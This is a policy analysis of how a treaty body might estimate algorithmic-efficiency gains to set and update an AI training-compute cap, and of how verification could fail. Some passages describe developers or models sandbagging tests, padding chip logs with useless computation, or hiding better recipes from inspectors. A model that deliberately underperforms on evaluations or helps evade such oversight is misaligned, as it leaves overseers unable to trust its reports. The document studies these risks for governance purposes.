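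The gain in an AI skill might really be infinite, and the cap then depends on which average is used. If the gain is infinite in one skill and 2x in another, the arithmetic and geometric means are both infinite and the cap falls to zero. The harmonic mean is 4, which gives a cap of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The body could make the gain finite by assuming that the skill would have taken the largest run anyone could have afforded in the reference year, but the cap would then depend on a guess about the size of that run. Suppose a model trained with a new recipe acquires the skill at 10^23 FLOP. If the largest affordable run was 10^26 FLOP, the gain is 1,000x, and its geometric mean with 2x gives a cap of 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the largest affordable run was 10^27 FLOP, the cap is 7 × 10^21 FLOP.

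A cap below the frontier can avoid this problem. A skill that the reference recipe could not produce with 10^24 FLOP is above the agreed ceiling by definition, so the body doesn't need to know how far above it is. If a new recipe produces the skill at 10^23 FLOP, the cap must be lower than 10^23, whatever value of E the other skills give. Once the body has checked that the stored reference models didn't already have the skill, it can use the same ladder of training runs to find the least compute at which the new recipe produces it.

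### Weights hidden in the choice of benchmarks

The weights in a capability index depend on which benchmarks go into it, so people can still argue over them even though a statistical fit combines the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that if someone splits one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, their method gives it about double the weight. The fit minimises the total squared error, with one term for each score. The two halves have nearly the same scores as the original benchmark, so each original score is in effect counted twice, although the questions are the same.

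With a geometric mean, for example, gains of 20x in mathematics and 2x in writing give an E of 6.3. Splitting the mathematics test into two tests, each with a gain of 20x, raises E to 9.3. This lowers the cap from 1.6 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, even though the models and questions are the same.

Test designers may skew an index unintentionally by writing more tests for skills that are easy to grade. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current version of the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so erratic tests have less influence. But if a reliable test were split in two, the halves would still count as two reliable tests. A body could prevent this by fixing a total weight for each skill and dividing it among that skill's tests. Epoch AI already publishes separate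 indices for software engineering and mathematics, so estimating E for each skill looks feasible, at least where there are enough tests.

The tests also need replacing, because benchmarks saturate in one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. To keep the scale comparable, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The choice of those two numbers doesn't affect E, which depends only on the ratio of the gain from better methods to the gain from more compute. Rescaling multiplies both gains by the same factor. But new benchmarks can stretch one part of the scale more than another. If new tests stretched by 20% the part of the scale where methods have improved, but not the part that shows how much extra compute helps, the capability index's yearly gain would rise from about 6x to about 8x, even if every model kept its rank.

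This has happened in a related index. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured how quickly the price of using AI falls after adjusting for model quality, which he rated on a scale built from 64 benchmarks. Ten of these link older models to newer ones, and six of the ten showed signs consistent with leaked questions. When Zhu removed the six and refitted the scale, the ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the measured fall in price slowed from about 59% a year to 32%. When he handled measurement error the way he had specified in advance, the fall slowed less, from 40% to 29%, and the difference could have been chance. A price index, like E, depends on the distances between models, which can change even when the ranking stays the same.

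Zhu's index was also distorted by a bad link between two months. The paper's first version covered the period up to August 2026 and found that prices had fallen by 52% a year. The August prices came from live web pages, while those for all earlier months came from archived copies. The median price change for the 203 models with prices in both July and August was zero, but the change of source made the index drop. The revised version ends in July and gives a fall of 40% a year. If a technical body changed its benchmarks or test software between two estimates, it could mistake the effect of the switch for progress in the same way. It should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while before it retires the old one.

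The result for the price of a completed task was weaker still. This price can rise while the price per word falls, because reasoning models write much more text for each task. The first version concluded that it had stopped falling, and the revised version withdraws that claim. The direction of the estimate depends on how many months each calculation covers and where the series starts:

| Method | Series starts | Yearly change in price per task |
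|---|---|---|
| One calculation over all months | April 2025 | up 36% |
| Overlapping 7-month periods | September 2025 | up 120% |
| Overlapping 13-month periods | March 2026 | down 38% |

Every row's uncertainty range includes zero, so the data are consistent with either a rise or a fall. One reason is that Zhu had only one round of measurements of words per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. If the body had to set a limit with data like these, the choice of period would determine whether the limit went up or down.

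### Conventions to settle in advance

Before it sees any results, the body would have to settle at least the following choices.

| Convention | Choice that gives a higher E and a lower cap | Choice that gives a lower E and a higher cap |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for combining skills | Largest gain or arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean or smallest gain |
| Weights | More on fast-improving skills | More on slow-improving skills |
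| Later tuning of the reference recipe | Counts as progress | Counts as part of the old recipe |
| Scale, if gains grow with size | Larger runs | Smaller runs |
| Skills that no reference-year model had | Part of the average | Left out |
| Chaining noisy results | Arithmetic means | Harmonic means |
| Choice of tests | Older tests with leaked questions | Sealed tests |

The timing matters because a government that knows the results can work out which convention suits it. Zhu registered his methods before he ran any estimates and kept a public log of every departure from them. He still moved the end of the main period after seeing the August figure, but he had a good reason, and the log lets readers judge it. A technical body could register its methods and log departures in the same way, and also publish what E would have been under the conventions it rejected.

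For a ban like MIRI's, the best index is probably the largest gain among a short list of skills that the parties consider dangerous, because a single such skill may be enough to cause harm. But the largest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. If five skills have each improved 6x and each measurement is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, the largest result will typically be near 10x. The body can reduce this bias by taking the geometric mean of several sealed tests for each skill before it compares skills. It should use chaining only when it can no longer compare models directly with the stored reference models.

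## Data that only developers hold

The technical body can settle its conventions in public, but a handful of companies hold most of the data it would need to apply them. In a review of existing estimates for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds that the error ranges of published rates for pretraining run from about 1.1x to 300x a year, and he thinks the main reason is a shortage of good data. His own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he admits that he might give a different answer on another day. After one year, a cap of 10^24 effective FLOP would allow 10^23 actual FLOP at his central figure, and anywhere from 2 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 within the interval.

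### What the body needs and who has it

| Data | What the body would use it for | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, split by stage | Every estimate of E | The developer; a cloud provider knows the chip-hours |
| Dates of training runs | Dating each gain, since a company may release a model long after training it | The developer and any cloud provider |
| Scores of released models | Comparing published models | Anyone with access to the models |
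| Scores of unreleased models | Finding the most efficient developer | The developer |
| Scaling-law fits | Predicting how a gain changes with the size of the run | Mostly the developer |
| Ablation results | Deciding which techniques to test | The developer, apart from published research |
| Code and training data | Repeating a training run | The developer, apart from open projects |

With the code and training data, the body could measure almost everything else in the table by training models itself. Companies guard both closely. Anthropic (2023), for example, planned to restrict knowledge of its training techniques even among its own staff once its models became dangerous enough.

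MIRI's draft treaty would fill part of the gap by letting inspectors see the code and data of every declared run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They would not automatically see what companies had learned before the agreement, which determines E on the day the treaty takes effect. That knowledge includes the results of small experiments that companies ran to prepare for much larger models, and a recipe developed for a run of 10^26 FLOP may also be the most efficient one at 10^23 FLOP.

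### Estimating compute from outside

An outsider can estimate a model's training compute in two main ways. One is the rule of six operations per parameter per unit of text. The other starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × top speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved

Suppose a company used 1,000 A100 chips for 30 days. At full speed they would have performed 8 × 10^23 FLOP, but chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data. If an analyst knows only that the chips achieved between 30% and 50% of full speed, the estimate ranges from 2.4 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^23 FLOP. For a closed model, the analyst may also have to guess the number of chips and the length of the run.

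These errors affect the cap proportionally. If the body overestimates a new model's compute by a factor of two, E will be half its correct value and the cap will be twice as high as it should be. If its estimates for the new model and the reference model are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, E will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. The body would remove one of the two errors if it trained the reference model itself.

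Even with good compute figures, estimates of effective compute can be very uncertain. Ho compares OpenAI's GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a model the company released openly about five years later. Both took about the same training compute, but the newer one does much better on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Ho uses the relationship between compute and scores in older GPT models to derive a gain of 2x to 5x a year. Compounded over five years, the ends of that range differ by a factor of almost 100.

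Post-training is harder still, because Ho finds too little public data on its compute to estimate a trend. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, and they advised regulators to leave it out of the count. They also noted that post-training can improve a model as much as 5x to 20x more training compute would. Their advice suits a rough filter but not an estimate of E. If a model matches the reference after 10^23 FLOP of pretraining and another 10^23 of reinforcement learning, E is 5, but an analyst who knows only about the pretraining would put it at 10.

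### How developers have measured effective compute

Some developers have used effective compute in their own safety rules. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch later improvements. It planned to track effective compute with measures such as a model's loss on test text. According to Heim and Koessler, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also used effective compute to decide when to run safety checks.

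Such a jump is hard to measure precisely from loss, because small errors in the loss or in the estimated floor have a large effect on the result. With the slope of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for a modern transformer, a 4x jump lowers the part of the loss above the floor by 12%, and a 3.1x jump lowers it by 10%.

Anthropic also wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still about 6x short of the dangerous level in effective compute. After the first year, it reported that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish this margin, because its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Even with full access to its own data, Anthropic couldn't say how much more compute its model would need to reach a given ability. Estimating E is easier in one respect, because the body compares existing models and doesn't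 have to predict what a larger one will do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the 4x trigger, but the company now planned to measure it on a weighted set of data from danger-related fields such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. It had no measure for fine-tuning and better prompting, so it required new tests after six months' worth of those improvements.

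The same policy contains an estimate of how fast effective compute had grown across the industry from 2018 to 2024:

4.2x (more compute) × 2.8x (better algorithms) × 3x (better post-training) = 35x a year

The last two factors imply that E grows 8.4x a year, which would reduce the cap to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP after one year. Without the post-training factor, the cap would be 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Anthropic took the 2.8x from Epoch AI's public research on language models, which is also the source of the 3x in MIRI's draft, and called the 3x for post-training an informal estimate. Anthropic may have had better figures that it preferred not to publish, but the example suggests that a company's private records don't necessarily contain a ready-made value of E.

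Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its danger levels in terms of what models can do. One of them is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The company gives the example of a year in which 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms produce a combined gain of 9x. Doubling the pace would raise that year's gain to 81x.

Errors in measuring effective compute mattered less for Anthropic than they would for a treaty. If effective compute grows 35x a year, a 4x jump takes a little under five months. If Anthropic measured a jump as 4x when it was really 8x, its tests would come just over two months late. The same twofold error in a cap would let every developer train with twice the intended compute.

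These internal figures could still help the body. If a new model has four times the effective compute of the previous one and used twice the FLOP to train, better methods account for the remaining factor of two. However, the body couldn't simply combine figures from several companies, because each may use its own baseline and test data. Anthropic also measured every jump from the last model it had fully tested, so errors would build up from one model to the next, as they do in a chained price index. Heim and Koessler think a standard method could one day make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but for now they consider it best suited to use inside companies.

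### What reporting rules already provide

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a reason to ask about efficiency. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP when necessary, in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements. But as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the article has no formula for doing so, so the Commission would need something very like E.

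One of the Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, also counts the operations used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune a model. Heim and Koessler object that scaling laws describe only pretraining and that developers fine-tune a model too often to keep remeasuring it. For a cap, the broader count is still safer, because developers could otherwise move compute into uncounted stages.

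When the Commission decides which models pose a systemic risk, it can consider their parameter count, the amount and quality of their training data, their training compute and their capabilities. That information would help compare published models, but it doesn't include ablation results or scaling-law fits, and a description of data quality wouldn't let anyone repeat a training run. The compute threshold for the Act's stricter duties is ten times as high as the cap in MIRI's draft. Those duties usually wouldn't apply to a small model that matches the reference with a fraction of the compute, although such models provide the best evidence about E.

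The compute figures themselves may be wrong. Ansari reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that they all rely on what developers report. None of the three has an independent technical way to check a figure, or to find out whether a developer left out a training run or used distillation to stay under a threshold.

### Four ways to obtain the rest

A developer that wants a looser cap has a reason to make its methods look worse than they are. It could overstate the compute used to train a model or hide how good the model is. Heim and Koessler warn that companies might choose favourable tests or sandbag, meaning deliberately perform badly on tests.

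Once the cap is in force, a developer near the limit has a reason not to overstate compute, because it wants its declared run to look small. That reason doesn't apply to models trained before the agreement, which determine the first value of E.

| Method | What it can prove | What rivals could learn | How a developer could hide a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | Little by itself, but it puts claims on record | Whatever leaks from the files | Overstate compute or omit a model |
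| Inspection at the developer's premises | That records, code and hardware agree | Methods and research plans | Keep the best work somewhere else |
| Running a submitted recipe in a sealed facility | That the recipe reaches a result with a given amount of compute | Only the result, if the seal holds | Submit an inferior recipe |
| Chip-usage logs | How much computation the monitored chips did | The size and timing of projects | Add useless computation to the run |

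*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep a confidential register of advanced models. Before deploying a model, a developer would file the model's parameter count, the compute used in training and post-training, the amount and origin of the data, a general description of the architecture and any test results. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year, and governments could fine them a share of their turnover for breaking the rules.

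This design keeps the burden low, but it would miss much of the data that a cap requires. It covers only deployed models more advanced than those of 2024, and developers could maintain entries for only the most capable models in each family. The body instead needs data on the cheapest models, including any that a company never released. McKernon and colleagues also describe a better precedent, the EU's chemicals law REACH, which requires companies to register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year. A register of training runs could likewise start at a low amount of compute.

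Inspectors could check a developer's filing against its experiment records, code and hardware. Inspectors already confirm what American laboratories that handle dangerous germs and toxins disclose. Some of the developers' records may soon be easier to search, because Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI look through them for security threats and other problems.

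Anthropic also plans to let outside experts review its risk reports, which it publishes with details of its training methods removed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, can request a review and approve the reviewers. This is a precedent for confidential access, though the reviewers' task is to judge risk, not to measure efficiency. Companies would also find treaty inspectors harder to accept, because under MIRI's draft some inspectors would come from a rival state. Even if inspectors returned documents at the end of a visit, they would remember what they had read.

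The developer could instead bring its code and data to a sealed facility, where the body supplies the chips and a secret test. Only the amount of compute used and the test scores would leave the facility. The body could follow the same procedure as in its own reference runs, and its staff would not have to read the code.

A successful run sets a lower bound on E. If the recipe matches the reference with 10^23 FLOP, E is at least 10, but the developer may have withheld a better recipe. The body can check for this using the developer's released models. If one of them reached the same level with half the compute, according to the chip logs, the submitted recipe wasn't the best available. The check fails if the developer has never released a model trained with its best methods.

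Cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing, and Ansari rates these logs as the most readily available source. However, each company has logs only for its own customers, and nobody collects them for developers who own their chips. Software can also recognise AI training from its pattern of activity. It was right 95% of the time in tests on ten model architectures, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against people who try to disguise their work.

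A counter on the chip would be harder to avoid. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

Even perfect counters would have a serious weakness for this purpose, because they would count useless calculations along with useful ones. By MIRI's figures, a run of 10^23 FLOP takes one H100 about 1,170 days, or 16 of them 73 days. A developer who claims to have used twice as much can make the logs match by running useless calculations for another 1,170 chip-days, at a cost of around $100,000. Logs can therefore expose a developer who reports too little compute, but to catch deliberate waste, somebody has to examine the code or repeat the run.

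The methods work better together. Logs limit what a developer can claim in a filing, and a sealed run shows whether the recipe needs as much compute as the developer claims. A developer could still withhold a recipe, and only its staff may know about it. Anthropic's 2025 policy lets employees report breaches anonymously within the company. The parties could set up a similar channel to the technical body and protect the people who use it.

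### What the other side learns

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. According to an account in War on the Rocks, an online defence and strategy magazine, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the countries signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors on the ground.

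The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this tension to explain why arms control is rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same building. Missile silos are easy to see and have one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The article places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve commercial products, military programmes and intelligence work. An inspector who checks a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

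That argument concerns agreements to declare large training runs. The data needed to estimate E are more dangerous to share, because inspectors could take an efficient training recipe home and help their government break the treaty in secret. With a recipe that is 20 times as efficient, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could match a run of 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks instead of two years.

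Satellites and heat sensors can find a data centre without anyone going inside, but they can't show how efficient its training methods are. The reply that new technology lets states verify more while intruding less therefore applies to counting chips much more than to estimating E.

A more promising approach is to separate the fact the inspector needs from everything else and let the inspected party check what leaves the building. The article calls this filterability. Cryptography could help, since a chip might be able to prove how much computation it did without revealing the training process. The article says it is still conjecture whether such a system would withstand a government determined to defeat it, and Ansari finds that the tools treaties need most are also the least developed. The sealed facility suits filtering relatively well because the body needs only two results from it, the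 compute and the score. But the developer still has to trust that nobody copies the code when it enters the facility.

Results that look harmless individually can reveal something when combined. The article warns that a series of small disclosures could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better AI. Publishing E is itself such a disclosure. If E jumps from 4 to 20 one week after a company's sealed run, every rival learns that a fivefold gain exists and who found it. The body could publish a single figure for all developers on fixed dates, though this would cause some delay. It could also round E up to the next number in the series 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and so on, which would hide small changes but make the cap at most 2.5 times too strict.

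A ban also makes secret techniques less valuable commercially, because developers may use only approved techniques in monitored runs. The secrets remain valuable to a government that wants to be ready if the treaty collapses. Such a government has the most to lose from disclosure if it is ahead. According to the article, a leading government that believes its advantage will last would probably refuse monitoring altogether.

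The parties could discourage refusal by assuming that undisclosed methods are better than public ones. If public recipes give an E of 4, the body might add a factor of 5 for private ones and set the cap at 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers whose methods are twice as good as the public ones would then want to prove it, since the cap could rise to 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP if every developer did. A developer whose methods are ten times as good would prefer to stay silent, and the cap would still be twice as high as it should be.

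## How long an efficiency gain goes unnoticed

When a developer keeps a better recipe private, the technical body can't include it in E until it has evidence that the recipe exists and an estimate of what it saves. The cap stays too high in the meantime. The detection lag is the time between a developer's first use of an efficiency gain and the first outside evidence of it. The body then needs more time to estimate the saving from that evidence.

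### Two gains, stage by stage

A gain typically reaches a statistical estimate of E in six stages. Researchers discover it, their employer uses it in a large run, the model or method becomes public, testers publish scores, analysts estimate the training compute and how much compute the gain saves, and the gain shows up in a fitted trend. The table dates these stages for two of the largest recent gains.

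| Stage | Chinchilla scaling | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and first large run | Before 29 March 2022 | Before 12 September 2024 |
| Release and first scores | 29 March 2022 | 12 September 2024 (o1-mini) |
| Openly described method | 29 March 2022 | January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Outside estimate of the saving | March 2024 | 2 August 2025 |
| Fitted trend | March 2024 | Late 2025 |

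Chinchilla scaling, named after the DeepMind model that demonstrated it, is the 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the experiments behind it took about 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind published its fitted curves, so anyone could calculate the compute saving as soon as the paper came out. The study behind MIRI's figure of 3x a year, which modelled this change and fitted a trend through 2023, came out in 2024. A body that relied on trends would have waited until then to lower the cap, when it could have done so within weeks of the 2022 paper by reading the research.

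Reasoning models were harder to assess because OpenAI released them without explaining how to train them. Epoch AI dates o1-mini to 12 September 2024 and the full o1 to 17 December. DeepSeek described a way to train such a model in January 2025, four months after the first release. The first estimate of the gain, around 10x, came out on 2 August 2025, nearly eleven months after o1-mini, according to the publication list in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

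These figures are minimums because they count from release, and companies can use a new model internally for months before that. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The oldest had therefore existed for at least three months when METR described them on 5 November. For the same reason, a ChinaTalk article adds two months to the usual seven-month estimate of America's lead over China, although the two months are the author's guess. If OpenAI held o1 back for three months, the full delay before anyone outside the company could quantify the gain was about 14 months.

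When researchers publish a technique early, the body could finish its own test before the first large run that uses it. For example, Barnett's list dates the first paper on multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once, to April 2024. DeepSeek used its own version in DeepSeek-V3 eight months later.

### What the delay costs

Suppose E grows by a factor g every year and the body's estimate is L months out of date. After t years the correct value is g^t, but the body uses g^(t − L/12). The cap is then too high by the ratio of the two:

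g^t / g^(t − L/12) = g^(L/12)

The table applies this to the range of published rates, up to the 60x a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

| Delay | 3x a year | 10x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3x too high | 1.8x | 2.8x |
| 9 months | 2.3x | 5.6x | 22x |
| 14 months | 3.6x | 15x | 119x |

The parties could also decide how much error they will accept and set the deadline for revising the cap from that. To keep the cap within a factor of two of its intended level, the body has 7.6 months to revise it if efficiency grows 3x a year, 3.6 months at 10x and two months at 60x.

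The body can reduce the error by projecting the trend forward. If it assumes efficiency grows 3x a year and the true rate is 10x, a nine-month delay leaves the cap (10/3)^(9/12), or 2.5x, too high. Projection works for steady progress but gives little protection against a sudden gain. Reasoning training brought perhaps a 3x gain on some tasks, leaving aside the benefit of longer thinking, so the cap would have been 3x too high for those tasks from the first day. A longer delay gives more developers time to use the gain. In the nearly eleven months between o1-mini's release and the first estimate of the gain, a developer with 1,000 H100 chips could have completed about 27 runs of 10^24 FLOP.

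### Detecting a change of pace

Benchmark scores are public, so the body might be able to notice an acceleration without knowing its cause. Ho and colleagues tested this with the capability index they had built from many benchmarks. They generated artificial data in which models improved at a constant pace until a chosen date and faster afterwards. A typical set-up had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years, with each model scored on a quarter of the benchmarks. They fitted the index to these scores and drew two straight lines through the most capable models, letting the computer choose where the first line ended and the second began. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough relative to the first.

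With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when every model accelerated. Detection was slower when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time, but raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

The method is fast, but it raises many false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose that one period in ten contains a real acceleration and the method never misses it. Out of 100 periods, it would raise 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. If the technical body cut the cap after every alarm, it would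 usually be wrong. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, which for the technical body could mean starting a new set of reference runs.

On real scores, the method found a break in April 2024. The most capable models gained 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times the earlier rate. That is just under the 2x threshold, so the method didn't detect an acceleration.

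Nobody could have drawn that line in April 2024, because the models that made it steeper didn't exist yet. All the models that set new records after October 2024 were reasoning models. A straight line fitted to the data available at the start of September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress only slightly. METR, which tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, published the first hint in March 2025. Its report noted that this length might have started doubling every three to five months instead of every seven, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that the estimate depended on only six data points. Ho and colleagues published their fit in late 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures. Outsiders therefore had a hint 11 months after April 2024 and a convincing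 case after about two years.

Even the date of the acceleration remains uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024 in Epoch's own index, but a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's data. Ho and colleagues also warn that a real acceleration may be gradual and so have no single date.

A change in the index can correspond to a much larger change in E. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1x a year. With the average value of k from the index, 0.168, this growth alone adds 0.168 × ln 4.1, or about 0.24 units a year. Better methods would then account for the remaining 0.115 units before the break and 0.452 after it:

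before: e^(0.115 / 0.168) = 2x a year

after: e^(0.452 / 0.168) = 15x a year

This rough calculation assumes that compute grew at the same pace throughout and attributes the benefit of longer thinking to better training. But on these figures, a body that kept projecting 2x a year until the first hint in March 2025 would have set the cap about six times too high.

### Gains that look small at first

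Some gains go unnoticed even when the technique is public, because people have tried it only in small runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes techniques that work at every size from techniques that give large gains only with a lot of compute. Layer normalisation sped up training in the much smaller networks of 2016, and many developers still use it. By contrast, a small early test would have revealed little of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

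A small test can also hide a mistake that matters only at larger scale, as happened with the 2020 scaling rule that Chinchilla replaced. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes how later researchers traced the mistake to the rule's original experiments, which used small models, did not count the parameters that represent individual words, and gave every run the same warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises. Within the range of sizes tested, the old and new rules converge towards similar efficiency, and they diverge only in larger runs. Repeating the experiments at the same size would therefore have revealed little. The papers that explained the mistake appeared in 2024, two years after Chinchilla corrected it.

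Reinforcement learning can have a similar threshold, because a model too weak to find any correct answers has little to learn from. A laboratory that tried the method on a small model might reasonably conclude that it doesn't work.

A cap partly reduces this problem, because gains that appear only above 10^24 FLOP don't matter while nobody can train at that size. The body still needs to test promising techniques near the cap.

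### How a cap changes the evidence

The cases so far come from a period when companies competed to release models and researchers published freely. Both sources of evidence would shrink under MIRI's draft treaty, because developers would train fewer large models and researchers who found a forbidden improvement would have a strong reason to hide it.

Fewer models would make the statistical method slower. The artificial data contained 60 models a year, or 10 to 15 every two to three months. If the treaty reduced the number of new models to 12 a year, and the method still needed about 10 to 15 to work, detection would take around a year.

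The remaining models would also be poor evidence of efficiency gains made in secret. If MIRI's list of approved techniques works as intended, the declared models will show almost no gain in efficiency, whatever secret developers have learned. An estimate of E from published scores would stay near its starting value, and the body could infer from it only that declared developers are obeying the rules.

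The cap wouldn't stop the discoveries themselves. Barnett looked at 36 techniques that went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in each original paper. Nine needed almost none, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of the 36, as would a limit of eight H100 chips, which is half the number the draft leaves unmonitored. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

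All 36 papers in his data used less total compute than the draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and 24 used less than its threshold of 10^22. But many of these techniques only make better use of the chips and wouldn't change E. Excluding his two categories for efficient calculation and large-scale training leaves 20 techniques, such as new architectures, optimizers and ways of filtering data. Ten of those used less than 10^22 FLOP. The draft's limits apply to each run, while these totals cover all the experiments in a paper, so researchers could have done even more of this work without reporting it.

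The newer techniques took more compute. Twelve of those 20 date from 2022 or later, and 10 of the 12 used more than 10^22 FLOP. Barnett finds that among techniques that needed significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5x a year. If that continued until 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, and a cap at that level might slow research. But researchers had plenty of compute when they developed these techniques. With less, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon failures earlier.

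Other gaps in the data point the opposite way. Barnett counts neither failed experiments nor later papers that confirmed a technique in larger runs, so finding a technique and confirming that it works may take far more compute than his totals suggest. He also leaves out post-training and everything closed companies developed in private. A secret developer with a small cluster could discover many techniques but would struggle to learn which still work at 10^24 FLOP. The body could test techniques at that scale if it knew which ones to try.

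### AI systems that speed up the research

The most recent change that outsiders were slow to see happened at Anthropic. METR concluded from the company's internal data from August to October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3x to 3x. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. With a lot of uncertainty, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

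Released models showed less of the acceleration. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 reported a 1.7x acceleration, and METR's figure on the same kind of index rose to 1.9x when it included unreleased Anthropic models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. METR's comparison dates the faster period from October 2025, so the public got an independent estimate 13 months after it began, and only because Anthropic had invited METR in.

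METR had access to the evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative before it could be made public, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal on the grounds that details of what drives the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A technical body would face the same objection whenever it tried to explain a new value of E.

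The estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, making the latest year look faster by comparison. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, but METR considers such polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Outside Anthropic, Epoch AI reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

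If AI doubles the pace at which methods improve, a yearly gain of 3x becomes 9x. The error from a given delay is then squared, so a nine-month delay leaves the cap 5.2x too high instead of 2.3x. The body would have to halve its delay to keep the error the same.

A cap on training wouldn't remove this help, because MIRI's draft lets people keep using models from before the agreement. MIRI acknowledges that research restrictions would be harder to verify if many people had an AI that could do AI research. Someone with such a model could search for better training recipes using runs below 10^22 FLOP, which need no approval. The search would also need fewer human researchers, so fewer people could report it.

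## Fisheries: setting catch limits from uncertain stock estimates

Fisheries managers set legal catch limits every year for fish stocks that can't be counted directly. Scientists estimate the size of each stock from incomplete data, some of which comes from boats that would profit from a higher limit. Fleets also keep getting better at finding and catching fish, so a limit on hours at sea would weaken over time, much as a limit on FLOP weakens when algorithms improve. Many managers avoid this problem by limiting the weight of fish caught. A technical body can't limit capabilities in the same way, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it.

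### From catch records to a limit

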